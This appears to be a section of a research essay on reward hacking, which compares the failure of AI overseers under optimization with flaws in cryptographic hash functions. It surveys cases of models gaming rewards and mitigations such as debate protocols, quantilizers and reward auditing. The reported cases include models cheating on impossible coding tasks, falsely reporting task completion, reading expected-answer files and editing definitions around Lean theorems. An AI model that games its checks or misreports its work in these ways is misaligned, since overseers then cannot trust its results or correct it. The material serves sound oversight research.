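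OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1, and later models used such words even more. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned these creatures. In 76.2 per cent of OpenAI's datasets, the reward favoured outputs with the words over outputs for the same task without them.

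Responses with the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. During training, goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality, although the reward did not apply to them. Some of the model's outputs then became training examples, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor despite never having had the personality.

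The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, sometimes releasing a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two exploits. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The model also learned to ask more clarifying questions before risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor caught this through monitoring and fixed it by changing the reward.

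In the first case, the flaw was in the code that turned people's reactions to Composer into a reward, not in their judgment. Some Fiat-Shamir systems failed in a similar way, because of the code that connected sound parts. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make exploits harder to hide because they complain when a model fails to help them. This argument holds for broken commands but is weaker for flattery, which the users in OpenAI's trial liked.

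### What each kind of evidence can establish

Lyu and colleagues could establish cause because they controlled how often each starting policy produced a pattern and knew how often each judge accepted it. They had to plant the patterns to get this control, so they cannot use the experiment to estimate how common such exploits are in ordinary training.

Only a study with human evaluators, not one with an AI judge, can measure how much more often people make mistakes after a policy is trained. However, such a study needs tasks with known answers, and human oversight matters least on those tasks. The dispute over Wen and colleagues' code also shows that the result can depend on training details that the evaluators never see.

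Company reports show that flawed rewards can pass experienced developers' reviews and affect products with millions of users. The reports rarely isolate a cause, and they give no failure rate, because companies report only problems they noticed and chose to publish. Even the detailed goblin report omits how often the model mentioned the creatures before the reward took effect, so outsiders cannot calculate the habit's exposure.

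Reports of this kind are also more likely to cover exploits that are easy to see. OpenAI's staff and users could spot a goblin in an answer about software without knowing whether the answer was correct. A subtly wrong argument that convinces its readers is much less likely to prompt a complaint or an investigation.

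## Whether optimization makes the claim about location weaker

A cryptographer predicts that a system proved secure will fail through its imperfect part. Training can lead a policy to its overseer's mistakes, but this alone does not refute the cryptographer's reasoning. The reasoning has five steps when applied to an overseer.

1. A theorem shows that, with an ideal overseer, every policy that scores well is safe.
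2. The real overseer differs from the ideal one only in giving some wrong verdicts.
3. Any failure of the real system therefore traces to a wrong verdict.
4. Wrong verdicts are rare.
5. The remaining risk is therefore small.

Step 3 is the location claim and step 5 is the size claim. The repair claim is the further claim that correcting the wrong verdicts makes the system safe again.

### Location as a matter of logic

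Suppose developers train a policy until the real overseer scores it highly, and the policy turns out to be unsafe. By the theorem, an ideal overseer would have given it a low score. The two overseers must therefore disagree about some of the policy's outputs, and the real one is wrong about them. This argument does not depend on how developers found the policy, so it applies equally to a policy trained through thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning and to one picked at random.

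The argument also gives a minimum error rate. Suppose the theorem guarantees safety for any policy whose outputs an ideal overseer would accept at least 95 per cent of the time, and the real overseer accepts 99 per cent of an unsafe policy's outputs. The real overseer must then wrongly accept more than 4 per cent of that policy's outputs. This error rate is induced, and the same overseer may be right every time on ordinary outputs.

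The argument fails if training can produce policies that the theorem does not cover. Similarly, the attack on GKR worked because the usual proof assumed that circuits could not depend on the hash function. Theorems about debate assume that a debater only makes statements, but a real agent may also have tools. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents, some of which read the file of expected answers and reported a perfect score on 47 contract-analysis cases. The same agent instructions scored 68.1 per cent in a clean environment without tools. The agents were caught because they passed a case that no honest agent could pass. The failure came from their access to the answers rather than from a judge's mistake about an answer.

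A defender of the location claim could count the files, tools and test environment as parts of the overseer. The claim would then be true again, but it would mean only that the failure lies somewhere in the scoring system.

### When the component is a person's whole judgement

Tracing a failure to human judgement narrows the search much less than tracing it to a hash function. SHA-256 is a short program, and anyone can confirm a collision by hashing two inputs, whereas human judgement includes everything the evaluators know, assume or overlook.

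*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes tasks for which this is a serious problem. These tasks have no clear success criteria, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model is evidence about a much more capable one. Identifying the wrong verdicts on such a task requires a better judge than the people who gave them. The location claim can therefore be true for these tasks without helping anyone find the fault.

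Some failures involve no wrong verdict. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI agent is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and misleads them all, that probability is at least 5 per cent. Each paper's stated uncertainty may be correct, and the mistake comes from treating the papers as independent. In a debate, this kind of mistake would come from the verifier machine M, which combines the human answers and which the theorem assumes is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated judgements.

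### Errors that reviewers miss

The size claim depends on which outputs are used to measure how rare wrong verdicts are. A low error rate on the starting policy's outputs is poor evidence about the error rate on a trained policy's outputs. In the runs with Lyu and colleagues' four main judges, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance. When an exploited pattern was paired with an unexploited one, the exploited pattern belonged to the less accurate judge about 38 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

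Bowkis and colleagues apply this concern to a plan for automating alignment research. Under the plan, AI agents do a growing share of the research, and each generation helps estimate the probability that the next is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan can fail even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

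Its argument starts from the fact that training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges. Training makes the errors that reviewers notice rarer, but it doesn't select against the ones they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose that in every 1,000 papers, agents make 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They miss 18 errors, half of them subtle. Now suppose training reduces each kind of error by the percentage that reviewers caught, which leaves 9 of each. Reviewers then miss 9 errors, about 8 of them subtle, and the share of errors they catch falls from 82 to 50 per cent.

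The research in this example has improved, because fewer errors get past review. Concentration alone makes a clean review less reassuring, but it does not make the research worse. Training makes the research worse only if a hidden error earns more approval than honest work would, because such errors then become more common. This is most likely when honest work cannot succeed. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 per cent of samples.

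Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect hidden errors. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They may also produce more work than people can review carefully.

In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

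The paper does not measure how concentrated errors become, and it accepts that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily. The closest direct evidence is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the policy after it was trained. However, the set-up gave the policy little chance to earn reward honestly.

### Patching an overseer and training again

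When certificate authorities abandoned MD5, the forged certificates stopped working, and the rest of the protocol did not adapt to the replacement hash function. If training continues after an overseer is patched, however, the policy adapts to the patched overseer, so the value of the patch depends on which flaws remain.

Lyu and colleagues found that the time before exploitation begins is roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Suppose an overseer's most exposed flaw has an exposure of 4 and takes 50 training steps to spread. If the next flaw has an exposure of 3, patching the first delays exploitation by only about 17 steps. If the next has an exposure of 0.04, the delay is about 5,000 steps. Two such patches gave Lyu and colleagues only short delays, which suggests that other flaws were almost as exposed.

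They also wrongly predicted the next exploit after one of these patches. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, but it already accepted 26 per cent of the policy's answers, so training barely favoured the pattern. A list of an overseer's flaws is therefore not always enough to predict where the next failure will occur.

Patches can also look better than they are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge's improvement on a small set of examples substantially overstated how well it did in general. In the same paper, a meaningless change to an agent happened to suit the judge's phrasing and raised the agent's measured pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent.

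### Objections from the side of cryptography

A cryptographer may reply that security proofs already assume an adversary. A proof in the random oracle model covers every attacker within its query limit, including one who has planned the attack for years. The debate theorem even allows a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. A trained policy is just another adversary, usually weaker than the theorem allows.

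This argument defends the claim about where the flaws are but not the claim about how large they are, because the adversary in the theorem faces an ideal component. Developers often estimate a real overseer's flaws from its accuracy on ordinary outputs. To make a claim about size comparable to the one for SHA-256, they would need evidence that determined attempts to fool the overseer had failed.

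Another objection is that training is a limited search. Cryptanalysts study a function's structure and look for a way to exploit it, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already produces. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy without planted exploits against one of their most vulnerable judges. The policy produced one of the 14 known patterns only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the judge. In the main runs with planted exploits, the policies had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before they began to exploit it.

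This is a good reason not to treat every flaw as a disaster. But it depends on what the policy tends to produce, so a developer who changes the policy or its training data has to check again. A policy also needs little luck to find a broad flaw. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the required box, and a policy began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 rewards for such answers.

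The hardest objection to answer is that cryptography and alignment differ in the quality of their components, not in how much optimization those components face. SHA-256 has withstood far more search than any reward model, including the 54.8 nats of selection behind each Bitcoin block. If overseers were as good as SHA-256, nobody would worry about training against them.

MD5 shows that a function's flaws and the search for them both matter. MD5 reliably detects accidental damage to a file, because such damage leaves the digest unchanged with a probability of about 2^−128. But an attacker can make two different files with the same digest within seconds. MD5 has the same flaws in both cases, but only the attacker searches for inputs that exploit them.

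Overseers are also hard to build to the standard of SHA-256. The designers of a hash function do not care which digest an input gets, so they can scramble the input as thoroughly as they like. An overseer has to give high scores to good work, and it is most useful in training if it also gives partial credit for work that is nearly good. Partial credit guides the search towards better answers, but it can also guide it towards errors. Developers cannot remove all of this guidance without making hard tasks much harder to learn.

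### What an audit or retraining can do

Optimization could also make the location claim more valuable. If training makes failures more likely, it is more useful to know that every failure requires a wrong verdict, because developers then know what to audit. Lyu and colleagues showed that such an audit can need relatively few samples. They drew 4,000 from a starting policy, about 5 per cent of the number used in one training run. For ten runs, they recorded a prediction before training, and they correctly named the first exploited pattern in nine.

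This is probably the best reason for alignment researchers to want such proofs. But the audit had to examine the policy as well as the judge, and it relied on a list of 14 known flaws and on problems with known answers. When a person judges a long research report, developers have no such list and often no known answer.

Overseers also have an advantage over hash functions, because developers can retrain them on the outputs that fooled them. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, heavy optimization in the first round pushed true quality below its starting level. When each round restarted from the original policy, true quality after four rounds stayed above the starting level at similar distances from that policy.

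Those experiments took their verdicts from a gold model that was right by definition. If the overseer's mistakes come from the people who label the new outputs, retraining teaches it those mistakes again. Wang and colleagues report that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

Gains shrink with each round even when the labels are perfect. The formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount of true quality, so going from 4 rounds to 8 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2. It also predicts that retraining does not reduce losses from random noise in the scores. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the gold model. In every round, the two distributions became more similar at first, then diverged as the policy moved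 further from its starting point.

### Proof checkers as overseers

A formal proof checker is more like a hash function than most overseers are. Lean, a popular one, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. Developers can keep the kernel fixed during training, and a persuasive but invalid argument earns no reward.

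The kernel has had flaws, though all those described here need a specially built input. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers fixed five, each of which let someone "prove" a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of an AI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes another, found by Ramana Kumar, that worked even with Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this flaw, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this flaw and a different one in nanoda. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found and reported the other three using the company's internal models, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

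Two specialists, Max and Thomas, disagree about how far such flaws could mislead people. In *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?*, they bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean users. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning so often produces cheating. Thomas also expects AI systems to cheat, but thinks Lean offers so many ways to inspect a proof that experts will find the trick sooner.

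A model has already learned during training to exploit weaker points around the kernel. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 560 billion parameters to write Lean proofs. Around step 80, the model's success rate jumped because it had learned to cheat by editing the commands and definitions around the target theorem. The reward checked only that Lean accepted the file and that the theorem itself was unchanged. The researchers added a program that looks for such tricks, resumed training from step 80, and tested both versions of the model on 1,024 problems.

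| Check | Model trained with the original reward (step 100) | Model trained with the repaired reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The new program also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The repair raised the share of proofs that passed every check by 21 percentage points. It was still incomplete after 16 steps, because the new program rejected 29 per cent of the repaired model's proofs that passed the older checks. The result covers only the tricks that the program can detect. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes another gap of this kind, in which an older version of Lean could report success for a proof that had not passed the normal kernel check. It recommends using the strictest available checks for training rewards.

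Even a perfect kernel could check a statement that differs from the one people intended. *FormaRL* (2025) trained models to translate mathematical problems into Lean. When the reward required only valid Lean, the model quickly learned to give the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. Adding an AI judge to check whether the translation matched the problem prevented this, but the judge was another overseer that training could exploit.

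Wrong statements can be hard to notice even when nobody is training against the checker. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory with AI agents, found three false statements that had survived several rounds of review by the AI. The agents kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

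A dispute about the Riemann hypothesis shows why the distinction matters. The Lean archive released as its proof contains 175,187 machine-written files and came without a paper. A critic, Nielsen, noticed that the archive defines one geometric condition as "true" and concluded that the archive proves only a tautology. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) tests this conclusion by tracing how the proof uses the condition. An empty condition inside a proof may show that a step contributes nothing, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. It would be much more serious in the final statement, because the theorem might then mean less than its name suggests.

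For software, the statement has to describe the machine as well as the program. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a 1.6-million-line proof, written mostly by AI agents, about xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor. The paper stresses that it proves a precise theorem and does not show that the system is free of bugs.

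Developers can narrow the gap by not letting the policy write or change the statement it has to prove. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), a separate agent writes each statement before the prover sees it, and the software prevents the prover from changing it, so the prover cannot choose an easier theorem. But if the statement doesn't match what was intended, the prover may produce a correct proof of the wrong thing, and more optimization will make it better at doing so.

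### Pressure and flaws together

The table sorts these cases by how hard a search presses on a component and how many flaws that search can exploit.

| | Few exploitable flaws | Many exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pressure | SHA-256 used to detect accidental damage to files | MD5 used to detect accidental damage; a reward model consulted once, to choose between two drafts |
| Strong pressure | SHA-256 in Bitcoin mining; a proof checker used as a training reward, with a fixed statement and strict checks around the kernel | MD5 used to certify websites; an AI judge that a policy is trained against |

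Under weak optimization pressure, the size claim can hold even for a poor component. Using a reward model to choose once between two drafts can at most double the frequency of a flawed output, so an error that appears in one of every 10,000 outputs would appear in at most two. Training against the same reward model could make that error appear in nearly every output. If a component has few exploitable flaws, the size claim can also hold under strong pressure, as it has for SHA-256. Optimization undermines the size claim mainly when the pressure is strong and the component has many exploitable flaws. The repair claim is also weak in that case, because after one flaw is fixed, the search finds another.

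The location claim does not depend on a system's place in the table, provided that the theorem covers every policy that training can produce. Its practical value does vary, because programmers can reproduce and fix a fault in a proof checker's kernel, whereas a fault in "human judgement" may be impossible to find.

An overseer's place in the table also depends on details that are easy to miss. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* used the same kernel before and after the repair, but beforehand the whole reward belonged among the systems with many exploitable flaws, because the text around each theorem was editable. AI judges also differ from one another. For example, xVerify had few flaws that the policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments could exploit.

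Developers often learn how many flaws a component has only after a strong search, as cryptographers did with MD5. Developers have much more control over the optimization pressure, because they choose how long to train, how far the policy may move and whether anyone audits the overseer first.

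## Assumptions and designs that allow for optimization

Besides limiting the optimization pressure, developers can change what they assume about the overseer. For example, a theorem about debate could allow for some wrong answers from people and still guarantee a safe result.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. In its protocol, Alice defends a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as rejected. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the human judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

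Suppose Alice defends a false statement and can win only because people get certain questions wrong. Those questions make up at most a fraction ε of the total, so Bob can mark exactly those and supply the right answers. Even if training teaches Alice every mistake people make, she gains nothing from it if Bob knows them too. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still succeed after any change Bob is allowed to make.

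Bob can also overturn correct answers, so Alice sometimes loses when her statement is true. Suppose there are 10,000 equally weighted questions and ε is 1 per cent, which lets Bob rewrite 100 answers. Alice's statement is true if more than half of 1,000 particular answers are "yes". If 700 are, Bob must change 200 to defeat her, so she wins. If 550 are, he must change only 50, so she loses even though her statement is true. If an argument needs every step to hold, Bob can defeat it by rewriting one answer.

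Irving's result less clearly holds when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob may then be unable to find people's errors or to describe them in a rule short enough to use.

### Which questions to count

The fraction ε depends on how much weight each question gets. Developers could weight questions by how often people ordinarily face them or by how often trained debaters ask them. The same choice distinguishes natural from induced error rates.

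With ordinary weights, the questions that trained debaters ask might together make up less than a fraction ε of the total weight. Bob could then rewrite every answer and Alice could never win, so the protocol would be safe but useless. If the weights are taken from the debates instead, the limit of ε does restrict Bob, and developers can observe how often each question comes up. But they must assume that people seldom err on questions that skilled debaters have chosen. Buhl and colleagues make this stronger assumption in their safety case, which requires human input to be reliable on the questions that people actually judge.

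Bob's rule covers every possible question, so he cannot write it out in full. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob once the debate topic is known, and asking the copy whether to reject each question. Developers reset the copy after every reply to keep its replies consistent. They can check that it stays within its allowance by giving it random questions, which takes no human judgement. But the copy must have worked out in advance which answers to reject. Irving would prefer to build up the rule during the debate but does not know how, because different branches of a debate can ask overlapping questions.

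### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how experiments could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One of the two ways Irving offered to set it is to pay for better answers, for example from a team of experts with more time, and compare them with the usual ones. If the two sets disagree on 3 per cent of questions and the experts are wrong on at most 1 per cent, the usual judges are wrong on 2 to 4 per cent. But this requires a limit on the experts' errors, and the comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both groups make.

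The other way to set ε is to raise it until the protocol stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as the task allows, which may not be enough. If debate stops being useful when ε reaches 3 per cent, and people are wrong on 5 per cent of questions, no value of ε is both useful and safe.

Dai also asked which true statements have arguments that survive Bob's changes, and gave a pessimistic example. The example replaces the human judge with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one program, T, stops. Alice has no proof, so she must rely on the oracle's answers about T and related programs. These programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can reject every relevant answer, and Alice loses even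 though the oracle was right each time.

Irving's reply did not address this example. The same problem could arise for any specialized subject, since everything people know about one protein may amount to far less than 1 per cent of all questions. It arises partly because Bob chooses his rule after learning the topic. If people's errors are the same whatever the topic of debate, he does not need to know the topic first to correct them. He could commit to a rule beforehand, but would then need to know people's mistakes on every subject. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people also make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, so their errors may not stay the same.

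### Arguments that depend on too few answers

A later protocol, by Li and colleagues, limits how much an argument may depend on any single piece of evidence. Bob can object that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her smaller claims, instead of disputing one of those claims.

Suppose Alice again needs a majority of 99 papers. If she lists two thirds of them as supporting her, Bob can check one of those at random and expose a false conclusion at least a quarter of the time. If she lists only 50, a single false paper is enough to make her conclusion false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object to the argument, in which case Alice loses. Li and colleagues measure how sensitive an argument is to errors with ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Bob can always choose what to check so that he exposes a false conclusion with probability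 at least 1/ρ.

This partly answers Dai's example, because sensitivity depends on the evidence in one argument, not on all possible questions. A true claim about one protein can survive if enough separate findings support it.

However, the protocol still depends on correct final verdicts, and with three levels of argument and ρ = 4 it needs about 300 of them. If people wrongly reject 1 per cent of true statements and a single rejection defeats Alice, she would lose about 95 per cent of such debates despite telling the truth. Bob could win even more often by steering the runs towards statements that people misjudge.

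Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs if it uses human judgement only as a black box. For d levels of argument, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d queries. Further progress therefore requires assumptions about how human answers relate to one another.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without a second debater by relying on computations that tolerate some errors. Suppose a computation gives the same result even if 1 per cent of the human answers are wrong. The AI system reports all the answers, and the verifier has people check 460 of them at random. If more than 1 per cent of the reported answers are false, the sample contains a false one about 99 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent or fewer are false, the result is still correct. The full protocol must also check that the system asked the right questions.

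Chen and colleagues suggest making computations less sensitive by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, though this leaves systematic errors in place.

### Correcting a subverted hash function

Cryptographers have solved a similar problem for hash functions. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2018) considers a supplier who has secretly changed a hash function on a tiny fraction of inputs. For example, mining software might return a digest of zero for any input that ends with a secret string. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the change, but the supplier could mine every block without doing any work.

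The correction uses random strings r₁ to r_ℓ, which someone draws and publishes after the supplier has delivered the function. To hash an input x, the user combines it with each string by exclusive-or (⊕), which flips the bits of x wherever the string has a 1. The user hashes each shifted input, combines the results by exclusive-or and hashes once more:

h_R(x) = h₀(h₁(x ⊕ r₁) ⊕ … ⊕ h_ℓ(x ⊕ r_ℓ)).

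The functions h₀ to h_ℓ are separate versions of the supplier's hash function, and the supplier may have subverted all of them.

One shift is not enough, because if h₁ misbehaves on a secret input m, the supplier can submit m ⊕ r₁, which the shift turns back into m. Two shifts can also fail, because the supplier can make h₁ react to a secret first half of its input and h₂ to a secret second half, then set each half of x separately.

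With enough shifts, the supplier no longer has enough input bits to set every function's trigger. Suppose inputs have 256 bits and each function misbehaves on one input in 2^40. For a given x, all ℓ shifted inputs are bad with probability 2^(−40ℓ). There are 2^256 possible values of x, so the chance that at least one of them has only bad shifted inputs is at most 2^(256 − 40ℓ). With six shifts, the supplier can still fit a 40-bit trigger for each function into one input, but with 20 shifts the chance is at most 2^−544. If even one shifted input is good, its random digest should make the combined value random.

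The full proof is harder because a subverted function can query the honest one at other points and try to cancel its contribution. *Crooked Indifferentiability Revisited* (2021) found several major gaps in the original proof. The version it examined uses 3n + 1 functions and 3n² random bits for n-bit inputs, or 769 functions and 196,608 bits when n is 256. A fuller paper, *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2024), fills gaps in the proof and gives tighter results. The protection has high overhead, but it works even if the attacker knows all the random strings.

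### What an overseer would need

This correction works partly because any random-looking value will do as a hash function's digest, so the corrected function can give completely different digests from the original. An overseer has to give each output a particular score, so the same correction would work for it only if its scores for random other outputs revealed the right score for the output being judged.

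For some mathematical tasks, a user can reliably get right answers from a program that makes mistakes, without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts numbers on a circle of fixed size, like a clock face, but gets a random 15 per cent of inputs wrong. To add x and y, the user draws a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so the majority answer from 101 repetitions, each with a new u, is right about 99 per cent of the time.

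Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to machine-learning models with hidden back doors. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that detects fraud with 90 per cent accuracy, but its maker can get any fraudulent return approved by slightly changing how the address is written. If the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, the authority can calculate a return's label from the model's answers on random returns. Each of those returns looks ordinary on its own, so the back door is unlikely to affect the answers. With the same method, an overseer with a low natural error rate would also have a low induced error rate.

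Querying the model only near the original input does not work, because the maker can corrupt all the nearby answers without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. Averaging an AI judge's scores over several paraphrases of an answer has the same weakness if the judge makes the same mistake on the paraphrases.

Nobody knows a formula for calculating the quality of a legal contract from the quality of random unrelated contracts. Debate comes closest when Bob picks smaller claims at random, but Alice writes those claims and can choose ones that people misjudge. The cryptographic method may therefore help with narrow tasks that have known mathematical structure, but it cannot yet correct general human judgement.

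### Quantilizers

When developers cannot correct an overseer, they can limit how strongly they select for its preferences. Jessica Taylor proposed one method, the *quantilizer*, in 2015. It ranks the starting policy's possible outputs by score, then picks at random from the top fraction s instead of the best one.

Sampling only from the top 1 per cent of outputs makes each of them 100 times as likely as before and all others impossible. If the top fraction s is kept, no output becomes more than 1/s times as likely. When s is 1 per cent, a flaw that appears in one in 10,000 of the starting policy's outputs can therefore appear in at most 1 per cent of the selected outputs. To calculate this limit, the developer needs to know how often the starting policy produces flawed outputs, but not what the flaws look like.

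This protection costs performance. The table gives the average gain if scores follow a normal distribution and the overseer is accurate.

| Top share (s) | Highest possible frequency of a one-in-10,000 flaw | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.37 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 3.96 |

For a given limit on how much more likely any output may become, a quantilizer achieves the highest possible average score. Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit as a quantilizer with s = 1 per cent but gains only 2.51 standard deviations. This quantilizer moves the policy 4.6 nats, slightly less than the 5.0 that Aouad and colleagues' all-pairs method could use with 10,000 comparisons.

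The method is less useful for hard tasks. If only one in a billion of the starting policy's outputs solves a problem, the developer needs a very small s to find a solution often, and the limit on flaws becomes too weak to help. The limit also weakens when an agent quantilizes each of its choices separately. With ten choices and s = 1 per cent, a harmful sequence can become 100^10 times as likely. To keep the original guarantee, the developer must rank whole sequences of choices.

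### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Another approach is to use several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Pessimistic scoring does this by taking their lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested such methods in 2023, using a set-up based on Gao and colleagues' work. The methods nearly eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, and did the same under reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty.

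These methods work only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models overrates 10 per cent of flawed outputs. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same flawed output only once in 100,000 cases. But if all five overrate the same 1 per cent of flawed outputs because they learned from the same data, the combined error rate cannot fall below 1 per cent, and selection favours those outputs.

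In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in ensembles of reward models. Using an ensemble reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because every member could make the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members differed from the start of pre-training than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Bowkis and colleagues are similarly concerned that AIs doing research may produce more correlated outputs than human researchers do, because the AIs share weights, data and training.

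### Relabelling and auditing before training

Developers can also look for an overseer's flaws by training a policy to exploit them. Such a policy may find flaws that nobody has listed, whereas the audit by Lyu and colleagues ranked 14 known flaws by exposure.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems trained against a frozen reward model. A "Hacker" learns to get high scores without being caught. An "Auditor" reads the reward model's internal activity and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers. Developers then train the real policy on the reward multiplied by a factor that depends on how likely the Auditor thinks the answer is to be genuine, so suspicious answers receive little reward.

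The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models they tested. Sycophancy is how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, and test gaming is how often it cheated on programming tests.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Test gaming | Programs that passed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
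| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's outputs reduced both kinds of exploitation more than the ensemble did. The ensemble averaged its members' scores rather than taking the lowest, so it did not test pessimistic scoring. Beigi and colleagues also tested retraining the reward model on outputs that ensemble members disagreed about. This left sycophancy at 47.6 per cent and test gaming at 36.4 per cent, which they attribute to biases the members shared.

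The Auditor did best on every measure except helpfulness, where it came within a point of the reward model alone. But test gaming remained almost five times as common as before training. The Auditor's examples of good answers came from human preferences that the researchers had checked against known correct results. Developers often lack such results for the tasks where overseers are weakest. The Auditor does not change during the final training. Beigi and colleagues expect it to hold up because the Hacker searched harder for exploits than an ordinary policy would, but a more capable policy might find exploits that the Hacker missed.

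### Evaluators kept out of training

A developer can keep one evaluator out of training and use it only to check the result. The policy then receives no reward for fooling that evaluator, so a gap between the evaluator's scores and the training rewards can be a sign of overoptimization. This works best if the held-out evaluator's errors are unrelated to those of the training overseer.

The evaluator also becomes less independent each time a developer acts on its scores, as any reused test set does. If the developer releases the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions of a policy, and the evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's score will on average be too high by about 1.9 standard deviations of those errors. A final check needs an evaluator that played no part in the choice.

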